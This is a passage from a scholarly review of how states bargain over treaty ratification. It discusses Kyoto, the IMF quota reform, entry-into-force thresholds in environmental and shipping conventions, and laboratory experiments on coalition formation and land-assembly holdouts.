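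The American delegation insisted on keeping emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to show more flexibility. It ultimately accepted a cut of 7 per cent, even though the unanimous Senate behind it gave it an unusually good excuse to refuse.

### Why Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate

After Kyoto, the Clinton administration tried to persuade large developing countries to accept voluntary targets. Argentina announced in November 1998 that it would, and the United States signed the protocol within a day. China and most others did not follow. One American interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that without these countries the Senate would have "shredded" the treaty. Clinton never submitted it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the Senate's vote.

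The interviewees gave the most support to a less flattering explanation, though they also disputed it most. According to this explanation, the administration had given up on winning Senate approval before Kyoto and wanted a treaty that made it look committed to the climate. If the treaty never took effect in the United States, Clinton could blame Congress. Gore's concession on the target fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the administration could win over developing countries later. Some of the interviews took place a decade or more after Kyoto, and recollections that old cannot establish which motive Clinton had.

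Few interviewees thought that the Europeans had preferred a strong treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it. But a German and a Norwegian both said that negotiators had set the threshold at 55 per cent of emissions so that Kyoto could enter into force without American ratification. If so, they had considered that the United States might refuse. The threshold could still be met in that case, but not if Russia refused as well.

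### A statistical test on Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol is a good case for testing the theory of two-level games because many countries took part and each country's terms can be measured. If legislatures strengthen negotiators, governments that expected difficulty ratifying at home should have won looser targets. Countries with looser targets should also have ratified sooner. McLean and Stone tested both predictions.

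They measured each country's terms by subtracting its forecast carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 from its allowance, first under the 1997 terms and then with the forest credits agreed at Marrakesh. A positive number meant the country would have allowances to spare. They also recorded how long each country took to ratify between 1997 and 2003. Their measures of domestic politics included the type of political system, the time until the next election, the number and strength of parties, and whether the opposition controlled the lower house.

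They then used information available in 1997 to forecast how soon each country would ratify. In a sample of 133 countries, the forecast had no detectable effect on the terms a country received. The terms also had no detectable effect on how soon a country ratified, with either the 1997 or the Marrakesh figures.

Domestic politics affected when countries ratified. Among countries with targets, parliamentary systems ratified sooner than presidential ones, while right-wing governments and those facing an opposition majority took longer. Reluctant legislators could evidently delay ratification without winning their government better terms.

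The European Union had a much larger effect. Among countries that had targets and had not yet ratified, EU members were about 36 times as likely to ratify at any given time as comparable countries outside the Union, and applicants were about 22 times as likely. Among all countries, including the many without targets, members and applicants were two to three times as likely to ratify as others.

McLean and Stone explain this by what they call strategic delegation. European governments gave up the chance to plead domestic difficulties separately in return for far more weight when bargaining as a bloc. Applicants had less choice, because the Union could refuse them membership. They also seemed to accept harsher terms than other countries. The estimated difference in the model was about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the results showed no such penalty for existing members.

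In Poland, by one account, the hope of joining the European Union outweighed parliament's independence. The government had to adopt all of the Union's environmental laws and could negotiate only over when each would take effect. It asked for delays in nine areas and got them in seven. Polish officials feared that the Union would redistribute their spare Kyoto allowances after Poland joined, but the environment minister still presented ratification as politically useful for joining. When the European Commission later cut the country's planned allowances, Polish companies objected strongly, but the government had to accept the decision.

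Ratification itself was an easy vote for the Polish parliament because, after Marrakesh, Poland could emit 17.4 per cent more than it had in 1990. The case shows what the European Union could impose on an applicant once the rules began to cost Polish companies money, but it is a poor test of whether a parliament would have ratified a treaty it disliked.

### What the test could have missed

The data cover only 35 countries with targets, and about 25 of them belonged to the Union or were applying to join. That leaves about ten countries where an independent legislature's effect on the terms could be seen.

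The forecasts of ratification also contain little information about legislatures. When McLean and Stone used only what was known in 1997, no measure of domestic politics clearly predicted when a country would ratify. The main predictors were whether a country belonged to the European Union, was applying to join it, or was a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. A finding that such a forecast did not affect a country's terms is therefore weak evidence about whether a difficult parliament did.

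The estimate for applicants needs caution too. A penalty of 300 million tonnes is larger than the entire 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of every applicant with a target except Poland. But every applicant with a target was a former communist country, and the same model gives those countries a bonus of about 350 million tonnes, so the two largely cancel out. In effect, the model compares the applicants with Russia and Ukraine, and the applicants may have looked badly treated mainly because those two had unusually large surpluses.

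Averages across dozens of countries can also miss a concession to a single pivotal state. Russia ratified in 2004, after the timing data end, so it appears in them only as a country that had not yet ratified. Its surplus was far larger than the model could otherwise explain. McLean and Stone accept that Russia used ratification as a bargaining chip, but they attribute its success to Putin's tactics rather than a difficult parliament.

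Their results are good evidence that governments in general did not win looser Kyoto targets by pointing to their legislatures, but weak evidence about how much a legislature can help a government whose consent the others cannot replace.

### Congress and the IMF reform

At the International Monetary Fund, such a government supported an agreement but its legislature did not. In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double its quotas, the contributions that largely determine each member's votes. The reform would also shift about six percentage points of the quotas to fast-growing emerging economies and fill every seat on the Executive Board by election. Three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, had to accept the change to the board before the quota increase could take effect.

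The United States was therefore indispensable, since it alone could block such a decision by itself. By 2014, members with about 77 per cent of the voting power had accepted, so American acceptance was also pivotal. The Obama administration had helped negotiate the reform and wanted to accept it, but needed Congress to approve the larger American quota.

The reform required little of the United States. Most of the money would come from a credit line that the country had already promised to the Fund, and it would keep its veto. Some Republicans objected to the Fund's large loans to Europe or to the possible cost to taxpayers. In March 2014 House Republicans also suggested approving the reform in exchange for a delay in new tax rules for American political groups, a concession that foreign governments had no power to make.

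For five years the Fund had to rely more heavily on temporary loans from its members. China kept less than 4 per cent of the votes, although the reform would have given it about 6. In July 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to set up their own development bank and a $100 billion reserve pool. China also led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Frustration with Congress was one motive for these projects, but China had other reasons to want its own institutions.

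In April 2014 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, said they would ask the Fund to develop other options if the United States had not ratified by the end of the year. One option was to separate the quota increase from the change to the board. If everyone else's quota had doubled while the American one stayed the same, the American share would have fallen to about 10 per cent, too little for a veto. But separating the two also required 85 per cent of the votes, so the US Treasury could block that as well. The deadline passed, and the members adopted none of the alternatives.

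Congress approved the reform in a budget law in December 2015, and it took effect the following month. Legislators had pressed the Fund to end an exception that let it make very large loans to countries whose debts might be unsustainable. The Fund did so in January 2016, though its staff had already proposed the change in 2014. The change was a modest gain compared with the five-year delay.

### Uncertain votes and supermajorities

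Negotiators often do not know what a legislature will accept, because an election or some other event may change its position before it votes. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, found that more uncertainty about ratification does not always call for a less ambitious treaty.

Suppose negotiators value a treaty of strength *s* at *s*(16 − *s*), so they prefer a strength of 8. A legislature will approve any treaty up to some maximum strength. The negotiators' best guess of that maximum is 5, but it could be higher or lower by up to a certain amount, with every value in that range equally likely.

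| Guess may be wrong by up to | Best strength for the treaty | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 6.4 | 47% |

If negotiators can guess almost exactly what the legislature will accept, a small concession is worth making because it makes approval almost certain. But when their guess may be off by as much as 20 points in either direction, weakening the treaty by a full point raises the chance of approval by only 2.5 percentage points, so they do better to write a treaty closer to what they want and risk rejection. Negotiators at Kyoto who thought the US Senate would reject almost any treaty also had little reason to weaken the text to suit it.

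Köke and Lange also found that the need for domestic approval can lead more countries to join negotiations than standard models predict and can increase the gains from a stable agreement.

Supermajority rules can improve a country's terms for a different reason. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) modelled two groups that divide a fixed gain and must each approve the result. In their model, a group that requires a larger majority gets a larger total share. Sethi gives an example in the University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*. If the US Senate approved treaties by simple majority, Canada could offer a deal that benefited only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule, Canada must satisfy 34 states, so it has to offer the United States more overall.

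Delegating the talks to a committee has the opposite effect, because members outside it expect less and settle for less. Sethi and Yoo cite the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico, which gave Texas water from the Rio Grande and gave Mexico water from the Colorado River, on which California's farmers depended. A Texan chaired the Senate committee that handled much of the negotiation. The treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour one state at the expense of others.

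This model assumes there is a gain to divide. For Kyoto, a better division among American states would not have met the Senate's demand for limits on developing countries.

In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys questions another common assumption, that legislators approve any deal they prefer to none. Even legislators who would like any agreement can help their negotiator if they can reject a deal and expect a better one. That requires the other side to reopen the talks, which two governments may do fairly easily but a conference of more than 150 is much less likely to do.

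### When a legislature helps and when it only blocks

The clearest success for an American negotiator was Kerry's one-word change to the Paris Agreement. The Senate's opposition was believable, the other governments could live with the weaker word, and they had not yet adopted the text.

Each of the American failures lacked at least one of those conditions. The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution before Kyoto, but it demanded limits that developing countries would not accept, and many Europeans did not believe its threat. The IMF's governors had already agreed on their reform when Congress took it up, and negotiators had already agreed on the test-ban treaty when the Senate rejected it in 1999. In both cases, a refusal could no longer improve the main terms without reopening a bargain among many governments.

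The entry-into-force threshold determines who is affected when a legislature refuses to ratify. Kyoto could enter into force without the United States, so the Senate's opposition kept out only the United States. But that opposition also made Russia's ratification indispensable, which gave Putin leverage. The IMF's 2010 reforms could not take effect without the United States, so the other 187 members had to wait for Congress.

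A blocking legislature is also harder to win over with concessions than a president. Putnam points out that a concession helps only if it changes the votes of undecided legislators, however valuable it is to the country as a whole. Carter's White House secured wavering senators' votes for the Panama Canal treaties by offering public works projects, among other inducements, which Panama's government could not have done.

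## Comparisons across many treaties

Kyoto and the test-ban treaty are famous partly because they had trouble entering into force, so they may be poor guides to treaties in general. Several research teams have compared ratifications across dozens or hundreds of environmental treaties. They have learned a good deal about which states ratify and how states influence one another, less about the effects of thresholds, and very little about what individual states received for ratifying.

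### Whether thresholds attract ratifications

Governments often hold back from a treaty because they do not know whether others will cooperate. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that thresholds make ratification easier by addressing this uncertainty. It treats a threshold as a provision point, economists' term for a rule that contributions to a shared project count only once they reach a set total.

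An older comparison of 55 regional and global agreements similarly found that those with precise targets and entry thresholds tended to attract more ratifications. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental treaties, describes this comparison, which comes from a working paper by Leinaweaver.

The correlation is weak evidence of an effect, because negotiators choose the threshold with some idea of how popular the treaty will be. Suppose they require 50 ratifications when they expect 100, and only two when they expect ten. Treaties with high thresholds would then collect more ratifications even if the threshold had no effect on states' decisions to ratify.

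The timing of ratifications would be a better test. If states ratify because they might be pivotal, ratifications should speed up as a treaty nears its threshold and slow down once it is in force. If states mostly copy one another, the threshold should not affect the pace.

The largest studies can't separate imitation from the effect of an approaching threshold. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, tracked whether each of about 160 countries had ratified each of 220 environmental treaties, year by year from 1950 to 2000. Ten additional ratifiers were associated with roughly 20 per cent higher odds that a given country would ratify in a given year. But their model doesn't include how many more ratifiers the treaty needed, so either effect or both could explain the increase.

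In the same model, the odds of ratification fall steeply in the years after a treaty opens. Bellelli and colleagues likewise conclude that the first year is crucial and that a treaty "cools down" afterwards. This makes a demanding threshold riskier, because a treaty that does not reach it early must get its last ratifications from governments that have had years to lose interest.

### Who ratifies and who follows

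Spilker and Koubi focused mainly on strict treaties and difficult legislatures. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantitative targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds that a country ratifies in a given year.

| Feature | Change in the odds of ratification |
|---|---|
| Hard treaty | 24% lower |
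| Legislature must approve by a supermajority | About 32% lower |
| Legislature must approve by a simple majority | No clear effect |
| Treaty offers assistance to all members | About 35% higher |
| Treaty offers assistance only to developing countries | About 73% higher |

Compared with letting the government ratify alone, requiring an ordinary parliamentary vote made no clear difference, but requiring a supermajority did. The United States alone did not account for this result. One weakness is that the study uses information on constitutions as they stood in 2007, after the period it covers.

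The assistance figures are the closest measure in these data of what countries get for ratifying. They cover money and technology that a treaty offers to a whole class of countries, so they cannot show what a single holdout obtained.

Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019), in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, tried to measure how one state's ratification affects another's. They used 198 agreements from 1972 to 2000, according to the Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019). For every pair of states, they estimated whether a ratification by one makes a ratification by the other more or less likely over the next three years.

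Removing the American ratification of the 1992 climate convention from the data and recalculating every other country's chances lowered Russia's estimated probability of ratifying by 2000 from 85 per cent to about 40 per cent. The model shows no significant direct link between the two countries, so most of the estimated influence is indirect, through other states.

A threshold does not explain this pattern. The climate convention needed any 50 ratifications, and it had already been in force for nine months when Russia ratified in December 1994. Campbell and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations. Some of the strongest links are hard to take literally. The one from Cape Verde to Botswana, for example, may only mean that the two countries responded to the same things at similar times.

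The studies conflict less than they seem to on how neighbours affect ratification. An earlier study by Bellelli and colleagues found that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. Campbell and colleagues report that states are less likely to ratify once others on their continent have done so, which they connect with free-riding. But in their model, too, more ratifications in a region go with a higher chance that the next country ratifies. Links in which one country's ratification discourages another's are few, and they are more common between countries on the same continent.

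Powerful states can also deliberately influence whether others ratify. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, studied the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which regulates trade in genetically modified organisms. The European Union supported it and the United States opposed it. Countries tended to side with whichever of the two they depended on more, economically or diplomatically. This fits the argument that a treaty's powerful supporters entice other states to ratify and its powerful opponents discourage them. The same pattern would appear, however, if dependent governments followed a patron without being offered anything.

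### What climate negotiators want from a threshold

The survey of delegates in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* shows why it is hard to treat thresholds as a cause independent of the countries negotiating them. Small countries wanted many members, while delegates from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition, usually meaning former communist economies, wanted emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to enter into force without their countries.

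The last preference is surprising after Kyoto, whose high emissions threshold had worked in Russia's favour. A government that expected to win concessions for its ratification again should want another high threshold, while one that expects to stay outside should want a low threshold, so that the treaty restrains others and nobody blames it for the treaty's failure. The survey result suggests that the second motive was stronger, although questionnaire answers may differ from the instructions negotiators receive.

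If governments get the thresholds they want, a treaty with a low threshold will often be one that some important states already intended to avoid. Their intention to stay out would then cause both the low threshold and the poor participation.

### Tonnage thresholds in shipping

Shipping treaties often weight ratifications by gross tonnage, a measure of ship size. A ship counts toward the state where it is registered, whoever owns it. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register ships for owners worldwide, and in 2016 they together had about two-fifths of the world fleet. The table compares three shipping conventions with the Montreal Protocol, which used a weighted threshold for ozone-depleting chemicals.

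| Treaty | States needed | Weight needed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship registration convention | 40 | 25% of world tonnage | 1986 | Not in force |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Ballast water convention | 30 | 35% of world tonnage | 2004 | 2017 |
| Hong Kong ship-recycling convention | 15 | 40% of world tonnage, plus recycling capacity | 2009 | 2025 |

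The treaty with the highest percentage requirement took effect fastest. The 1986 convention, which would have tightened the conditions under which states register foreign-owned ships, had the lowest requirement, at 25 per cent, and has never taken effect. That requirement was low enough that no flag state could have blocked the convention alone, but too few governments wanted it.

The ballast water convention covers the water that ships take on for stability, which carries living organisms from one sea to another. Liberia joined in 2008 and the Marshall Islands in 2009, so two of the three big registries gave up any leverage early. By the spring of 2016, the parties held just under the required 35 per cent of world tonnage. Finland, with well under 1 per cent, took the total past the threshold on 8 September, and the convention entered into force a year later.

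Finland was pivotal that day but easy to replace, and it received no known concession. Panama, with almost a fifth of world tonnage, could have completed the threshold at any time, but it joined a month after Finland had done so, when its ratification was no longer needed. Staying out would not have exempted its ships from the rules in members' ports, because the convention requires members to treat visiting ships from non-member states no more favourably than those of members.

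Shipowners did gain from the long wait. The original text set deadlines for installing treatment equipment, starting in 2009, and many passed before the convention entered into force. In 2013 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, recommended tying the deadlines for existing ships to the date of entry into force instead. The following year it agreed to review the rules for testing equipment, which owners considered unreliable, and in 2017 it gave many existing ships two more years. Governments made some of these changes expressly to encourage ratification, but ships from every flag state benefited, including states that had joined long before.

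The Hong Kong convention, which sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships, has a more complicated threshold. Besides 15 states and 40 per cent of tonnage, it required the ratifiers to have a combined recycling capacity, measured by the tonnage each recycled in its busiest year of the previous decade, of at least 3 per cent of their combined fleets' tonnage.

A large flag state that joined therefore helped meet the tonnage condition but made the recycling condition harder to meet. Ratifiers with fleets totaling 500 million tons needed 15 million tons of recycling, and if a state with 200 million tons of shipping and no recycling yards joined them, they needed 21 million. Five countries (Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey) recycle nearly all the world's large ships, so few states could supply the difference.

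India and Turkey joined in 2019. Bangladesh and Liberia both ratified on 26 June 2023, which met the threshold. The ratifiers needed Liberia to reach the required tonnage, and once Liberia was counted, they also needed Bangladesh to reach the required recycling volume.

Bangladesh had some of the leverage that Russia had in 2004, since few other countries could take its place, but it is known to have received less. Since 2015, Norway had funded a programme run by the IMO, at a cost of a few million dollars, to train workers and help the country prepare for the convention. This covered part of what ratification would require, whereas Russia's trade concession was unrelated to the cost of Kyoto. Bangladesh also had its own reasons to act by 2023. A 2018 law gave its yards five years to meet the convention's standards, and competing Indian yards were already improving. No concession to Liberia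 is publicly known.

### Montreal's threshold and its trade ban

The Montreal Protocol was due to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified by then, and it did. The ratifiers accounted for just over four-fifths of consumption, about 15 percentage points above the threshold. The United States had consumed roughly 30 per cent of the world total in 1986, so the protocol could not have taken effect on time without it.

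The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and they later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members as well. A non-member could therefore lose its supply if it had no chemical industry of its own, or its customers in member countries if it did.

In the ten-state example, a threshold can support a trade ban by keeping the treaty from taking effect until it has enough members for the ban to work. Once seven states have joined, an outsider would lose 5 by joining if there were no ban. Suppose each member's ban reduces every outsider's payoff by 0.8 and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged. With three members, an outsider loses only 2.4 from the ban, which is too little to make it join. With seven, it loses 5.6, so the remaining three states do better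 by joining, and all ten end up with 4.

The ban does not weaken a state whose ratification is needed to reach the threshold, because the ban applies only once the treaty is in force. In the example, the equal-split price of the seventh ratification would rise from 13 to 16, since the others would have more to gain. The United States was in that position under the Montreal Protocol, but it was a leading supporter and ratified early, in 1988.

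Statistical studies support the view that trade mattered, though the measured effects are moderate. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Wagner in which other countries' ratifications shortened the time to ratify the Montreal Protocol by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days, and trade ties seemed to contribute most. They also review Neumayer's comparison of six treaties, which found that a country's level of trade was related to ratification only for the three that restricted trade. Wagner's estimate measures how much ratifications encouraged one another, so it does not isolate the effect of the trade ban, and this encouragement might be weaker for other treaties.

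China and India stayed out at first despite the ban. Both expected to use far more refrigerators, and therefore more of the chemicals, as they grew richer. In 1990 members meeting in London created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. They set it at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Few treaties have put such a clear price on particular states' participation. But the protocol had already been in force for more than a year, so neither country was pivotal. Their leverage came from the damage they could do as outsiders, and the money helped cover the costs of compliance.

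### How common bargains like Russia's are

Among Kyoto, Paris, Montreal, the test ban, and the ballast water and ship-recycling conventions, only under Kyoto is a state whose ratification would bring the treaty into force known to have won a large concession on an unrelated matter. These six treaties are not a representative sample, since people have studied most of them because they were important or troubled. Still, the opportunity for such a bargain is unusual, because most multilateral treaties enter into force after a fixed number of ratifications, and far more states are normally eligible than the threshold requires.

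Secret or informal bargains may make the true number higher. Treaty databases record ratification dates and features of the text, but not concessions such as quietly dropping a trade dispute. McLean and Stone's measure of Kyoto allowances does capture concessions, but only those written into the climate rules, so it would have missed the one on gas.

Researchers can also miss concessions if they look only around the date of ratification. *Before Ratification* argues that a state that wants a treaty may change its own policies in advance, in ways that benefit groups in the partner country whose support is needed for ratification. A researcher might conclude that the policy change and the later ratification were unrelated.

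The records also omit drafts that negotiators abandoned because one state demanded too much, though they include treaties that attracted few ratifications, like the ship registration convention. When negotiators lowered a threshold to avoid a likely holdout, the original threshold appears only if someone wrote the history of the talks. The surviving treaties therefore probably make holdouts look less harmful than they are.

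The choice of treaties also affects the comparison. Diallo, in a project comparing entry rules, left out bilateral treaties because their rules hardly vary and would have skewed the results. That is sensible for studying thresholds, but it excludes the most common setting in which one government can demand concessions from another in return for its consent, because a bilateral treaty always needs both states.

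In treaties among many states, payment usually seems to take the form of assistance to a whole group of states, written into the treaty and tied to the cost of complying. Separate payments to a single decisive state appear to be rare, but nobody has counted them well enough to say how rare.

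## Laboratory experiments on thresholds and holdouts

Treaty records rarely show what a holdout would have accepted. In a laboratory, researchers decide what each outcome is worth to each player, so they can tell when someone has refused a profitable deal. In threshold experiments, players choose whether to join an agreement that takes effect only if enough join, and they can't pay one another. In land-purchase experiments, one buyer needs plots from several sellers, and any of them can hold out for a higher price.

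### Choosing a threshold and meeting it

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) tested whether groups would choose a sensible threshold. Six players each started a round with 10 points. A player could give them up, which typically gained everyone, including that player, 4.5 points, so nobody had reason to contribute alone.

The group first voted on the minimum number of members the agreement would need. For 60 seconds players could see one another's votes and change their own, and the most common number won. They then decided one at a time whether to join, seeing how many others had joined or declined, so every player knew when a refusal would prevent the agreement from taking effect. Twelve groups each played 20 rounds with the same players throughout.

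In half the groups, every contribution was useful, so the group earned the most if all six players joined. In the other half, contributions after the third were worth nothing, so the group earned the most if three joined and three stayed out.

| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the best threshold | 86 of 120 rounds | 59 of 120 rounds |
| Players then met it | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
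| An agreement of any size formed | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Groups that required all six members to join almost always succeeded, because no one could free-ride and a single refusal would have made the group fail.

Groups that needed only three members had much more trouble. Under a three-member agreement, a member ended the round with 13.5 points and an outsider with 23.5, compared with 10 each if no agreement formed. In 31 rounds, these groups voted to require all six players instead. Each player then got 13.5 points if the agreement formed, the same as a member of the three-member agreement. The higher threshold left three players 10 points worse off and gave nobody more points, but it made the payoffs equal.

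When the groups chose a threshold of three, they missed it in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. By blocking, the player gave up 3.5 points and deprived each of the three outsiders of 13.5. Voting for the threshold and then blocking the agreement is consistent if the player hoped to be an outsider but preferred no agreement to being a member while others did better.

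McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to inequality aversion. In their model, a player's dissatisfaction grows with the average amount by which the others are ahead. A member of a three-player agreement trails three of the five other players by 10 points each, an average of 6 points across all five. A player who dislikes each of those 6 points as much as losing more than about 0.58 points will refuse the gain of 3.5. But the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so some players may have refused to join to push free-riders into joining later.

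### Refusing to let others free-ride

Players used refusal in that way in an earlier experiment, reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006). Each of four players received 20 points a round. Every point a player contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four, or 0.65 in some groups. Players first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the agreement took effect only if every willing player approved it.

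| Players willing to join | Approved, return of 0.4 | Approved, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3% | 38% |
| Three | 23% | 37% |
| Four | 69% | 91% |

At the higher return, three members would each have ended up with at least 38 points under the agreement, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, yet they turned it down almost two-thirds of the time. They gave up less by refusing than this comparison suggests, because players in these groups contributed 8.5 points on average even without an agreement, which left them with about 34.

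Kosfeld and colleagues describe four groups in which one player dropped out after several successful rounds. Each time, the other three rejected a three-member agreement and cut their contributions. In three of the groups the dropout came back in the next round, and the fourth group had no rounds left. Governments that meet every year at climate conferences might discipline one another in this way, but a state normally ratifies a given treaty only once.

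Players also block agreements when they have little chance to discipline anyone. In *Not It*, McEvoy reshuffled groups of ten players every round. Agreements formed in 96.2 per cent of rounds when joining was cheap and the threshold was three members. They formed in 61.5 per cent when joining cost about twice as much and the threshold was six, although members would have gained slightly more from an agreement.

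The expensive version needed more members and also left a wider gap between members and free-riders. To separate these effects, McEvoy and Stranlund (2020) held the threshold constant and found that agreements formed less often as the gap widened. Resentment of free-riders therefore reduces participation even when the threshold is no harder to reach.

McEvoy's early players were also more likely to decline when joining was expensive. In theory, the first players to decide should all decline, as in the ten-state example. In the expensive version, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions declined, and 88 per cent of successful agreements had exactly six members. In the cheap version, most of the early players joined, and those who wanted to free-ride waited until others had met the threshold. Likewise, more countries than necessary may ratify an undemanding treaty, while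 ratifications of a demanding one may stop at the threshold or just short of it.

It is less clear how far these results extend to larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that agreements almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve players instead of four. McEvoy's groups of ten did much better, at least when the threshold was low. His players knew the threshold in advance and could watch others decide, and these conditions may matter more than group size.

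McEvoy and colleagues argue that voting on a threshold helped their groups, which earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum when everyone was needed. They compare this with 60.5 per cent in an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues and 22 per cent in one by Dannenberg and co-authors, neither of which let players choose a threshold. But the 60.5 per cent is a share of the possible gain from cooperating, whereas the 87.5 per cent includes points that players would have kept without cooperating. Measured as a share of the gain, the result for McEvoy and colleagues is about 80 per cent, which is still higher, but the games also differed in other ways. For instance, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined when members had to take full account of the benefits to one another.

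### One buyer and several sellers

A buyer who needs several adjoining plots is in much the same position as a coalition that needs several ratifications. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, reported in *Who's Holding Out?* (2016), a buyer had up to five periods to buy plots from two sellers, and each plot was worthless to the buyer without the other. No player knew what the land was worth to the others. Each period without a deal cost all three players 5 per cent of their earnings.

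Sometimes the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, so no sale should have happened. The buyer got both plots in 23 of the 32 negotiations where a sale was worthwhile. Other groups had either a third seller, whose single plot was worth 80 per cent as much to the buyer as the other two combined, or a buyer who could force a sale.

| | Two sellers | Substitute plot available | Buyer can force a sale |
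|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections of profitable offers by sellers of the pair | 22.6% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Average length, in periods | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Value lost to delay | 15.0% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Value lost in all | 18.1% | 11.5% | 18.6% |

Sellers were much less likely to hold out when buyers had a substitute, even an inferior one. Forced sales saved time, but buyers and sellers spent 13.7 per cent of the available value fighting over the price. Treaties have no equivalent to a forced sale, because nobody can compel a state to ratify.

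The losses in the table look modest because the available value includes what the land was already worth to its owners. If one counts only the value that depended on the negotiation, players captured 46 per cent of it with two sellers and 65 per cent with a substitute.

Winn and McCarter blame buyers more than sellers for the failed deals. Sixty per cent of buyers' last offers were below the offer that would have maximised their expected profit, and in four of the nine failed deals no seller had rejected a profitable offer. The profit-maximising offer was calculated from a model with only one round of offers, so a lower offer may have been sensible in a longer negotiation. Still, some deals failed because the buyer offered too little, and a coalition that underestimates how much a state would lose by ratifying could also offer too little.

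In earlier experiments that allowed several periods of bargaining, negotiations failed between 0 and 41.4 per cent of the time, averaging 8.7 per cent, according to Winn and McCarter. They add that in most of these experiments a seller who kept the land earned nothing, so sellers could make money only by getting a high price. A state that does not ratify usually keeps what it already has, as did sellers who held out in Winn and McCarter's own experiment.

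Three conditions affect how often deals fail or drag on:

- **The number of sellers.** Winn and McCarter report that Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, found longer delays and more failures with more sellers, as the model of several indispensable states predicts.
- **Competition.** In the same experiment some buyers needed only two of three plots. All 64 of these groups reached a deal, in an average of 1.85 periods, although there were ten available. In another experiment with a spare seller, by Parente and Winn, 6 of 768 possible deals failed.
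- **The cost of delay.** Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, found that both sides bargained less aggressively when waiting was expensive. With several periods to bargain in, they completed nearly all deals whether or not delay cost them anything.

### Whether it pays to be last

In a 2009 experiment by Cadigan and colleagues, sellers who held out earned more on average than those who did not. The same pattern appears across many laboratory studies, according to a paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre.

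In *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012), sellers clearly expected an advantage from selling last. The experiment had one buyer and four sellers who could message one another. When sellers discussed a joint strategy, they mostly talked about the order in which they would sell and who would go last, according to the paper's online appendix.

*Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) compared different bargaining orders, and some of its results contradict the usual view that the last seller does best. The seller who asks for more is not necessarily the last one, and a late seller who asks for too much can lose the deal altogether.

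Collins and Isaac also tested contracts under which no sale took effect unless all four sellers agreed. These contracts protected a buyer from being stuck with three useless plots. An entry threshold protects early ratifiers in the same way. The contracts helped buyers complete deals but did not leave them significantly better off. They did not stop sellers from asking for more, and sellers sent more messages about acting together under them.

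Owners hold out partly to exploit uncertainty about what they would accept, so some researchers have tried to make them reveal their true price. In *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2022) had owners declare a price for their land. A high declaration could raise the owner's tax, and a low one could let a developer buy the land at that price. Both rules led to more sales than declarations with no consequences, but the effects were statistically insignificant or soon faded.

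### What payments solve and what they complicate

Payments between players appear to make agreements harder to reach when everyone is needed. In the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, groups that chose a threshold of six when all six contributions were useful formed the agreement 95 per cent of the time. Winn and McCarter's buyers, who needed both sellers, completed 72 per cent of worthwhile deals. But the experiments also differed in what players knew about each other. Players in the threshold experiment knew what the agreement was worth to everyone, while sellers could pretend their land was worth more to them than it was.

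When some players can stay outside, the lack of payments between players becomes the problem. Groups met the three-member threshold less than half the time, a far worse record than in the average land-purchase experiment. In the version with equal payoffs, if each of the three outsiders had paid 5 points to a member, all six would have ended the round with 18.5, removing the inequality that players refused to accept. But if payments were allowed, a decisive third member could ask for 12 points instead of 5, and the haggling that slows land deals might begin.

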